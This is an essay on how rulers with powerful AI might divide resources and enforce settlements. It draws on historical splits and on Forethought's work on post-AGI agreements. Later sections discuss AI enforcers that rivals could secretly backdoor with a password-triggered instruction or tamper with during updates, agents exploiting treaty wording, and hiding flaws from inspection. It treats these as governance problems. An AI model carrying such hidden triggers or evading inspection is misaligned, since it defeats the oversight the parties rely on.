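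Suppose Ada first asks Ben to keep the night sky as people see it from Earth. He can agree while giving up almost nothing. But she also wants Cleo's support, and Cleo doesn't care about the view, so Ada argues instead that human beings have no right to take what isn't theirs. This persuades Cleo. Ben's offer to leave the visible sky alone no longer answers Ada's complaint, and if she accepts it, she will have to tell Cleo that she didn't mean what she said. She could then lose an ally and a reputation for sincerity that she may need later.

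People can sometimes make an issue divisible again after making it indivisible. Goddard (2010), in *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)*, argues that the same kind of political process hardened the disputes over Northern Ireland and Jerusalem. The 1998 agreement let people in Northern Ireland be British, Irish or both, and left a majority to decide which country it belonged to. In 1972, few politicians from either community would have considered that a respectable position.

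In *The Path to Intractability*, Ron Hassner (2006) agrees that perceptions harden, but puts more weight on time. He asks why states often can't settle old quarrels over land of little strategic or economic value. As a dispute ages, he argues, people come to see the territory as a single whole with clear boundaries, and find it harder to think of anything that could replace it. If the same happens to rulers, banning starships for 10,000 years would make a later division harder to agree on. Ben would lose almost no galaxies, but Ada would have had 10,000 years to get used to thinking of the empty sky as hers.

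Hassner is more pessimistic about holy places, which he thinks belief itself makes indivisible. On *holy places*, a page that summarises his work, he argues that a major shrine cannot be divided and that rival faiths share only minor ones. In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, Sosis agrees about shrines and holy objects but not about land. Sacred land is largely an idea and lacks a shrine's clear boundaries, so the idea can survive intact when the border on the ground moves. From 1972, Israeli governments called Gaza eternally united with Israel, but they gave the Palestinians control of it in 1993 and removed the Israeli settlers in 2005. During the first Gulf War, Saudi Arabia reluctantly admitted Jewish American soldiers, whose dog tags read "Protestant B".

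Sosis doesn't think people can drop such beliefs at will. He quotes Toft's warning that a stake people have made indivisible may be no easier to divide than one that is indivisible by nature, such as the baby in the story of King Solomon. His distinction still matters for Ben, who may be able to divide the sky with Ada if the untouched heavens are an idea to her, like a sacred land, but not if the whole sky is a shrine to her.

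How the others treat Ada may also affect how much she holds sacred. Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, scanned the brains of 38 young men of Moroccan origin in Barcelona who had expressed support for violence in jihadist causes. Before the scan, half of them played an online ball game in which the other players, actually a computer program, threw them the ball only twice in 30 throws. Afterwards these men were more willing to fight and die for values they had earlier been prepared to trade. The sample is very small and unusual, so this is only weak evidence. But if Ben and Cleo settled everything between themselves and told Ada afterwards, she might start refusing to bargain over things she would once have traded.

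### Two creeds in one empire

When the Roman emperor Constantine died in 337, soldiers killed most of his male relatives, and his three surviving sons divided the empire. Constantine II took Britain, Gaul and Spain, Constans took Italy, Africa and much of the Balkans, and Constantius II took the East. They also inherited a quarrel among Christians. In 325 a council of bishops at Nicaea had declared that Christ was of one substance with God the Father, but many eastern bishops thought this wording blurred the difference between the two. Constans supported the Nicene bishops, and Constantius supported their opponents.

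Both brothers saw this as a question about eternal truth and perhaps about salvation, and there is no halfway point between two creeds. But they could divide the churches between them, and for some years each did roughly as he liked with the bishops in his own territory.

People who crossed the border caused the trouble. In 339 Constantius drove out Athanasius, the bishop of Alexandria and best-known defender of Nicaea, who fled to the West and found support there. In 343 the emperors called bishops from both halves to Serdica, now Sofia, to settle the matter. The two groups refused to sit together, and each excommunicated the other's leaders. Constans then pressed his brother to take Athanasius back. Church historians writing about a century later quote a letter in which Constans threatened to restore Athanasius by force. Constantius was fighting Persia and couldn't risk a second war, so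 he gave way, and Athanasius went home in 346.

The split held for a few more years, until a coup rather than a doctrinal dispute ended it. In 350 Magnentius, one of Constans's generals, overthrew him, and Constans died as he fled. By 353 Constantius had defeated Magnentius and ruled the whole empire. The West no longer had its own emperor to protect its doctrine, and Constantius used his power to make western bishops condemn Athanasius and to press a new creed on both halves of the empire.

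The one war among the brothers suggests that they fought more readily over power than over creeds. In 340 Constantine II invaded Constans's territory and died in an ambush. Constantine II had sent Athanasius home from an earlier exile, so the two brothers were apparently on the same side in the church. Historians still disagree about how serious Constans's later threat was. Timothy Barnes, who has written a detailed study of Athanasius and Constantius, takes it seriously. It is harder to know whether Constans cared about the creed or was using it to embarrass Constantius, partly because Athanasius and his admirers wrote so much of what survives.

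Generals couldn't overthrow Ada, Ben or Cleo, because their soldiers would be loyal machines, but the three rulers could still quarrel over exiles. Suppose one of Ada's villagers crosses into Ben's territory because she doesn't want to die of old age, and Ada demands her back. Ben would have to betray the villager or quarrel with Ada. A border between them wouldn't settle the dispute, because the villager has already crossed it.

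### A line across a continent

Slavery divided the United States more deeply than religion did. When Missouri asked to join as a slave state in 1819, the country was about to have eleven slave states and eleven free ones, and northern congressmen tried to make Missouri free its slaves gradually. In the compromise of 1820, Congress admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one. It also drew a line across the rest of the land bought from France in 1803 and banned slavery north of it.

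The political scientist Barry Weingast argues that equal numbers of states mattered more than the line. Every state has two senators, so while the two sections had the same number of states, either could block a law that threatened it. The South needed this veto more, because the North's larger population gave it control of the House of Representatives. With the veto, southerners didn't have to trust northern promises to leave slavery alone. For the next thirty years, Congress kept the balance by admitting slave and free states in rough pairs. In 1846 the House voted to ban slavery from any land the country might win from Mexico, but the measure failed in the Senate, as Weingast's account would predict.

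The arrangement broke down as the country expanded, because the line of 1820 did not cover the land that the United States took from Mexico in 1848. California joined as a free state in 1850 with no slave state to match it. Where the line did apply, most of the land still open to settlers lay to the north, so the South could expect to fall further behind. In 1854 Congress repealed the line and let the settlers of Kansas and Nebraska vote on slavery. Supporters and opponents of slavery rushed into Kansas and killed one another. By 1860 there were eighteen free states and fifteen slave states. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency that year without carrying a single southern state, on a promise to keep slavery out of the territories. Southern states began to leave the Union, and a proposal to extend the old line to the Pacific failed because Lincoln and his party wouldn't accept any spread of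 slavery. Perhaps 700,000 people died in the war that followed.

As in Rome, people who crossed the border made the split harder to live with. Many northerners could tolerate slavery when it was far away, but far more of them came to hate it after the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required them to help catch people who had escaped.

Historians disagree about what caused the break. Eric Foner emphasises beliefs, especially the Republicans' conviction that slavery degraded all labour and threatened a society of free workers. Michael Holt gives more weight to the collapse of the old party system and to politicians who needed a new issue to fight elections on. Property was also at stake, since enslaved people had a market value of around $3 billion in 1860, more than the country had invested in railways or factories. If the dispute had been only about property, a payment should have been able to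 settle it. Early in the war Lincoln proposed to pay the slaveholding states that had stayed in the Union to free their slaves, and they refused. They may have refused partly from fear of living alongside free Black people, which no payment would have removed.

The compromise was also a bargain among white politicians at the expense of enslaved people, who numbered about 1.5 million when Congress drew the line and nearly 4 million when it failed. A split that keeps the peace among rulers can be a catastrophe for everyone living in one of the shares, so it is a mistake to judge it only by whether the rulers fought.

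Rulers without voters might have kept the line longer, since nobody could have won an election by attacking it, but they would still have faced the problem of growth. Suppose Ada and Ben agree that their territories will have equal weight in joint decisions, and then she keeps her villages as they are while he settles a thousand star systems. After a few centuries he may wonder why her one small planet should have as much say as all his star systems, and he'll have the means to insist on a larger say.

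### One party, one line

The leaders of the Soviet Union after Lenin's death in January 1924 look most like the three rulers. A handful of men in the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, governed a dictatorship, and they disagreed about what their revolution was for. Marxists had expected it to spread to the industrial countries of Europe, but revolutions there had failed. Leon Trotsky argued that a poor peasant country couldn't complete socialism on its own, so its future depended on revolutions abroad. At the end of 1924 Joseph Stalin argued that it could, although it wouldn't be safe from invasion until other countries had revolutions too. The party adopted "socialism in one country" as its policy in 1925.

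The leaders never settled their dispute by dividing territory or resources. The party had banned organised factions in 1921, and every member had to defend whatever policy it adopted. Unlike Musk, who could answer Page by helping to start another laboratory, Trotsky couldn't start another party. He also couldn't take a province and run it by his own theory, because all the leaders believed that the working class had one true interest and that only the party understood it.

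The Soviet leaders had divided power among themselves, though. Trotsky ran the army, Grigory Zinoviev ran Leningrad and the international communist movement, Lev Kamenev ran Moscow, and Stalin ran the party's secretariat. The secretariat controlled appointments, and Stalin used it to fill the party with officials who owed him their jobs. Trotsky lost control of the army in January 1925. When Leningrad's delegates opposed Stalin at the party congress that December, his allies replaced the city's leadership within weeks. By 1929 Trotsky was in exile abroad. Stalin had Zinoviev, Kamenev and his later ally Nikolai Bukharin shot, and he had Trotsky murdered in 1940.

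There is plenty of evidence that Stalin's dispute with Trotsky was about power. Zinoviev and Kamenev helped Stalin defeat Trotsky, then joined Trotsky in 1926 once Stalin had turned on them. Stalin sided with Bukharin, who wanted to industrialise slowly and let peasants prosper. Once the others were beaten, Stalin broke with Bukharin and industrialised faster and far more brutally than Trotsky had proposed. Trotsky, who was not a neutral judge, later wrote that "socialism in one country" suited officials who were tired of revolution and wanted to enjoy their positions.

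Other historians take the ideas more seriously. Stephen Kotkin argues in his biography of Stalin that Stalin was a sincere Marxist who forced peasants onto collective farms because he thought socialism required it, even though doing so put his own rule at risk. Richard Day has argued that Stalin and Trotsky differed less in practice than their slogans suggest, and that they disagreed about how far the Soviet economy should depend on trade with capitalist countries. If so, they could have compromised as easily as on any other trade policy. Goddard's argument fits this case well, because Stalin won by presenting a difference of degree as a choice between loyalty and treason to Lenin, and after that nobody could safely propose a compromise.

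Stalin's power came from thousands of followers who wanted promotion. Rulers with obedient machines would have no such followers to win over, but they would still need something to do the work that Stalin's secretariat did. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo govern equal territories, and a single AI system that Cleo's engineers maintain updates the software for all three sets of guards. Cleo could then take the other two territories whenever she liked.

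## Could the rulers bind themselves to a settlement?

A ruler who can take everything, as Cleo could if her engineers ran the software for everyone's guards, has little selfish reason to keep sharing it. Any settlement between the three rulers therefore faces the commitment problem. But unlike any king or president so far, they would have machines that might keep enforcing a promise after the person who made it wanted to break it.

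Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers how the United States and China could hold each other to a deal to share the resources that advanced AI makes available. Most of its suggestions would also suit Ada, Ben and Cleo. Forethought is fairly unsure whether they would work, but more hopeful than not.

### Growing in step

Ada and Ben could agree to grow at the same rate, so that neither became strong enough to overpower the other. If Ben grew too fast or took something outside the deal, Ada would retaliate a little, and he would lose more from the quarrel than he had gained. Forethought thinks this can hold if each side can see what the other has, if no single breach can be decisive, and if both care enough about the future. The Cold War treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons worked roughly like this, and each side used satellites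 and inspectors to count the other's weapons.

The two superpowers also agreed, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, to limit their defences, so that each stayed open to a counterattack and had less to gain by striking first. The rulers could do the same by each giving the others some way to disable their computers. A ruler who wanted to break away would then need a much bigger lead. But this is safe only if a ruler can still hit back after an attack. If the first strike can disable the other side for good, each ruler has a reason to strike before the others do.

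The main weakness of this plan is that one ruler could gain power in secret. Suppose that sharing gives Ben half of everything and a war would give him 40% on average. He could secretly build a weapon that would win him everything without a fight, but if Ada's inspectors found it first, the two would go to war on even terms. Building it is worth the risk if he has more than a one-in-six chance of finishing unnoticed, because at one in six he would get 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0.4 = 0.5 on average, the same as from sharing. If the weapon took five years to build, inspectors with a 30% chance of finding it each year would just about deter him. If AI cut the job to one year, they would need an 83% chance.

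Forethought worries that one side might easily build the crucial technology in secret. That technology might be an algorithm, which satellites couldn't detect the way they can count missile silos.

### Machines that refuse to cheat

Ada might threaten to wreck Ben's computers if he launches a starship. But once the ship has gone, carrying out the threat would gain her nothing and would start a war, so Ben may not believe her. Forethought suggests that each side could hand the decision to AI systems that would retaliate anyway. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand, which could launch nuclear missiles even if an attack had killed the country's leaders, was a crude version. An AI could answer a small breach with a small penalty. Ben could also give an AI the power to damage his own economy if he broke the deal.

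A system that automatically punishes attacks, and that nobody can call off, is dangerous because it might mistake an accident for an attack. If the chance of that were 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 years would be about 63%. Small penalties would make such mistakes survivable, but they wouldn't deter a ruler who could win everything by attacking.

An AI could also refuse to break the deal. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that carry out their owners' orders unless an order would breach a particular treaty. Ordinary people have had some power over rulers because soldiers could refuse to fire, and these agents would give Ada similar power over Ben. If he ordered his shipyards to build a starship in breach of the treaty, the agents running them would refuse.

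The article presents this as a way around some familiar obstacles. States dislike inspections that expose their secrets, and a country that leads in AI may stop sharing the benefits once it no longer needs other countries. If Ada could confirm that the treaty bound Ben's agents, she would have less need to know what he told them to do.

Agents might still exploit the treaty's wording. If the rulers banned ships from leaving the solar system, Ben's agents would have to decide whether a laser beam carrying a copy of a digital mind counted as a ship. The article considers having agents follow the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, or setting up a body to settle disputes, though Ada and Ben would then argue about who sat on it.

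Ben could also keep a second set of agents that obeyed every order. Ada would have to know that the machines she had seen were honest and that she had seen all of them, and few rulers would welcome such a search. *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty restricting AI research gives an idea of how far the search might go. Under it, an international agency would keep auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

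### An enforcer of their own

The rulers could instead build an enforcer together. Forethought imagines an impartial army that is run by AI systems required to uphold the deal and is strong enough to deter anyone from breaking it. States have never built one with human soldiers, because a world police force strong enough to be credible would also be the most valuable one to capture. Forethought thinks AI might change that, since both sides would design the enforcer's motives and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to check.

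If lock-in works, such an enforcer could last. Forethought thinks an institution that already dominated the world might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival institution, or leaving its territory to settle empty parts of space. Ada wants to prevent such settlement anyway.

But each ruler would have a reason to seek control of the enforcer. While building it, Ben's engineers could hide an instruction that the AI obeys only when it receives a password. Cleo's could tamper with it later, during an update. Requiring all three rulers to approve every change would stop any two from rewriting it against the third, but would also let any one block the repair of a fault. The enforcer's values might also change as it learned. Forethought suggests consulting fresh copies of the original and, at the extreme, preventing any reasoning that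 might change its values. An enforcer with a short list of rules could still do its job under that restriction, but it would never understand those rules better than it did when it was built.

Rulers can hand over their weapons to an enforcer without giving anyone a chance to gain by attacking. Suppose Ada and Ben have 100 robot soldiers each and transfer them ten at a time. If Ada delivers her first ten and Ben keeps his, he has 100 to her 90, which gives him about a 53% chance of winning if the odds simply follow the numbers. A war would then be worth about 0.42 to him, less than his half share. Near the end, a ruler who kept ten back would face an enforcer with about 180. However, if Ben had secretly rigged the enforcer, every transfer would make him stronger.

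Forethought also suggests that rivals could merge some of their functions, so that none of them could easily fight alone. Members of the European Union gradually merged their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. Similarly, Ada could run everyone's power stations while Ben made everyone's chips. The danger is that one side could become more dependent than the other. If Ben could manage for a year without Ada's electricity and she could manage for only a month without his chips, he could coerce her by withholding them. He could also secretly build a spare power station, which obedient robots might finish quickly.

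### An agreement with a review date

The rulers might find a settlement easier to sign if it didn't bind them forever. Forethought suggests a deal that covers only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years or so, with a commitment to negotiate about the rest near the end of that period. Its precedent is the Antarctic Treaty, which has kept the continent peaceful. It argues that the prospect of a review after thirty years may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

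*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) has no expiry date, but after thirty years any of the main parties can call a conference to review it. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, nobody did so when this first became possible in 1991, though any main party still can. If a majority at a review conference approves a change that hasn't come into force two years later, any party may give notice and leave after another two years. Countries with claims to Antarctic land kept them, but nothing they do there while the treaty is in force can strengthen those claims. Observers can go anywhere on the continent at any time. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty* (2024) traces the common but mistaken belief that the treaty will lapse in 2048 to a review clause in a later agreement on the environment.

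Terms like these might suit a ban on starships better than either a fixed end date or a ban that only a unanimous vote could lift. The ban would continue by default, but Ben could get it lifted if he persuaded Cleo to vote with him. Ada would get at least four years' warning. Ben also could not gain a right to any part of space by building there in the meantime.

Antarctica is an easy case, though, because no country has wanted its ice enough to fight for it. Forethought notes that whichever side is stronger when a deal comes up for renewal will get better terms, so both may race to become stronger and wreck the deal before then. A known end date makes this worse. If a deal ends after twenty years, neither side has any future cooperation to lose in the last year, so each expects the other to cheat. That removes the reason to cooperate in year nineteen, and the same reasoning applies to every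 earlier year. The Antarctic parties avoid this because they don't know which year will be the last.

### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

Forethought argues that some deals about the future can be made only before the parties know who will win, just as you can insure a house against lightning only before it is struck. While two rulers, Ada and Ben, both fear losing, each has a reason to promise the other a share. Once Ben knows that he can win, he no longer has that reason.

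In Forethought's example, two great powers each have an even chance of winning control of 10,000 units of resources, and the loser ends up with 1 unit. Both have logarithmic utility, so they value every tenfold increase equally, and going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If a tenfold increase counts as one point, 10,000 units are worth four points and 1 unit is worth none. The gamble is worth two points on average, the same as 100 units for certain. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times the least it would accept in place of the gamble.

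The gain from settling shrinks as the odds become more uneven. The table shows the fewest units each side would accept instead of the gamble, and how much of the total would be left to share.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite accepts | Other side accepts | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

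An even split suits both sides until the favourite's chance passes about 92%. Beyond that, the favourite wants more than half.

The two sides together lose on average by waiting for more information, even when one of them is already ahead. Suppose the favourite has an 80% chance of winning, and news next year is equally likely to move that to 70% or 90%. The amount left to share is 84% of the total today and would average about 77% next year. If the two always divided that amount equally, the favourite would still gain by waiting. But the other side could offer it a bigger share now that leaves both better off than waiting.

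These figures depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. Ben values every unit equally, so an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 is worth 5,000.5 units to him, and he would turn down an even split. If Ada also valued every unit equally, there would be no division both would accept, except to avoid the losses of a fight. Cleo is different if her wants have a limit. With logarithmic utility and even odds against Ben, she would need 100 units and he would need 5,000.5. That leaves about 49% of the total to share, though she would always end up with less than half. Early deals therefore do most for rulers who mainly want safety and least for those with unlimited aims.

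Ben and Cleo could also gain by trading risk. Suppose AI is equally likely to leave each of them with 100 units or with 10. In a deal that Forethought describes, someone like Cleo gives someone like Ben 30 units if they each end up with 100, and receives 8 from him if they each end up with 10. The deal raises Ben's average from 55 units to 66. Cleo valued her prospects as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units before the deal, and values them as much as a guaranteed 35.5 after it.

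Forethought goes further and suggests deals that depend on a future AI's answer to a philosophical question. Ada and Ben could agree to ask it whether digital minds can feel anything, in words they choose now. Ben wants galaxies only if the answer is yes. Suppose Ada values each empty galaxy equally and both think yes and no are equally likely. An even split gives Ada 0.5 of what she wants on average but gives Ben only 0.25, because his half is worthless to him if the answer is no. If Ben instead takes 60% after a yes and nothing after a no, his average rises to 0.3 and hers to 0.7. Both gain even though neither prefers some galaxies to others and they agree about the odds. Ada would also have no reason to fight after a yes, because her 40% is worth as much to her as a war.

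They would still have to agree on which AI to ask, and on what should happen if it couldn't tell.

### Deciding too soon

Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people would make them before they were wise enough. A ruler might later see that the reasoning behind a deal was bad from the start. This is different from insuring a house that never burns down, which loses money but isn't a mistake. Adults don't let children sign long employment contracts, for much the same reason. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for very little, and a few insiders ended up with enormous fortunes.

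Forethought suggests that people might have to show they understood a deal before signing it, or be allowed to stake only a limited part of their future resources, such as 10%. The parties could also agree to cancel a deal if some future AI judged it badly conceived, given what they knew when they made it. Ada, Ben and Cleo have no authority above them to impose these safeguards, but they could write them into the settlement. The cancellation clause could weaken the rest of the settlement, because any ruler who lost a bet would claim to have misunderstood it, and the AI would have to tell a real mistake from regret.

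Owen Cotton-Barratt takes the idea further in the discussion of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum post about Forethought's paper. He asks why people should fix the terms at all if they could agree on general principles of exchange and trust wiser people to apply them fairly later. That might suit two parties who share an idea of fairness, but Ada has less reason to accept it, since the wiser people might well decide that fairness requires filling the stars.

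### One AI for all three

The rulers might not need a border if they built a single AI to pursue a compromise between their aims and let it run everything. OscarD, a commenter in the same discussion, recommends this for the United States and China. He fears that two camps in space might fight, threaten each other or waste resources in a race, and thinks one mind could strike bargains between two moral views more easily than two rival minds could. The AI could also enforce the compromise. Michael Dickens replies that if the two countries could cooperate that well, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until most people agreed that someone knew how to make it safe.

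The rulers would have to tell the AI how much weight to give each of them. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if they all hold the same beliefs, any policy that can't be improved for one of them without hurting another maximises a weighted total of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that fixed weights can be wasteful when beliefs differ. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but if the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed right, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

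In general, an efficient AI keeps shifting weight towards whoever predicted its observations better, a rule that *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) develops further. Suppose Ada and Ben start with equal weights. Ada thinks there is an 80% chance that a colony on Mars will break away within a century, and Ben thinks the chance is 20%. If the colony breaks away, the AI multiplies her weight by 0.8 and his by 0.2, which leaves them at 80 to 20. If a second event happened to which Ada had also given 80% and Ben 20%, the weights would become 94 to 6.

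Both rulers should like this rule beforehand, because each expects an 80% chance of having 80% of the weight and a 20% chance of having 20%, which averages 68%. After the colony breaks away, Ben has a fifth of the weight. If the AI divided resources in the same proportion, he would get 0.2, half of what he would expect from a war. If he and Ada both valued every galaxy equally, the efficient policy would give her all of them. Critch and Russell accept that contracts like this help only if the parties stay willing to uphold them after the bets have been settled.

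Desai and colleagues tested the rule in a small simulation where an AI moved across a grid towards one of two goals. One owner believed that every step would succeed, and the other believed that one step in five would fail. In a world where steps never failed, the AI set off towards the second owner's goal, then turned towards the first owner's after eight consecutive successes. The second owner would have expected to do well until the AI turned, when his prospects fell sharply. The researchers suggest that a party in this position may be "tempted to end cooperation". In a world where steps could fail, the first failure cut the first owner's weight to zero, because he had been certain that failure was impossible. A ruler who had made her beliefs unshakeable could permanently lose everything in the same way.

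The rulers could make such a deal easier to keep by limiting how far the weights can move. If the loser always kept at least 40%, he would have nothing to gain from a war. Each would then expect 56%, which is less than 68% but better than a fixed half.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists other problems. Parties might lie about their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. If Ben knows something about Mars that Ada doesn't, she should take his confidence as evidence and might offer him extra weight in return for the information. An AI that served only Ada would also count as efficient, so the rulers would still have to bargain over the starting weights. The rule also doesn't stop anyone from tampering with the outcome, so Ada could quietly help the colony to rebel.

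A compromise goal can't leave the stars both empty and full, so if a single settled star would spoil everything for Ada, the AI would have to choose between her and Ben. In Critch's model, it can do this by drawing a random number before its first action and following one plan from then on. This avoids the weakness of the earlier coin toss, because the loser would already have handed over the weapons needed to fight the result.

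### Who would check the machine?

The rulers could rely on any of these machines only if they could give an AI exact aims and know that it would keep them. The same ability would let the winner of a war lock in his or her values for good. Without it, the rulers would have no reliable enforcer for a settlement, but a defeat would also be less final.

Nobody can yet do this reliably. Forethought expects that people eventually could, by testing an AI in many simulated situations and learning to read its thoughts directly. But each ruler would also have to be convinced by tests that the other two might have rigged. Ada could check the enforcer with her own AI, but if Ben's AI were more capable, he might use it to hide a flaw that hers couldn't find. She would also have to know that the chips were running the program she had inspected.

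A ruler could accept an enforcer without being certain it was honest. Suppose an honest enforcer would give her half of everything and a rigged one would give her nothing. If a war is worth 40% of everything to her, she should accept any enforcer with less than a 20% chance of being rigged. But if she has even odds of winning a war that would destroy only 2% of what the rulers are fighting over, the war is worth 49% to her, and she should refuse an enforcer with more than a 2% chance of being rigged. Rulers who could fight with little destruction would therefore need far better inspections of the enforcer.

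Timing is also a problem. Early on, when the odds are closest to even and a deal is worth most, the tools for monitoring and enforcing it would be largely untested. By the time the tools were good, one ruler might be so far ahead that he had little to gain from sharing. Ada and Ben could begin with a joint AI that only watches for launches, and extend its powers as they learned to check it. Cleo has less time. She would probably accept an enforcer that Ben wanted to test for decades, and the other two would have to wonder whether she was just in a hurry or already had secret access to it.
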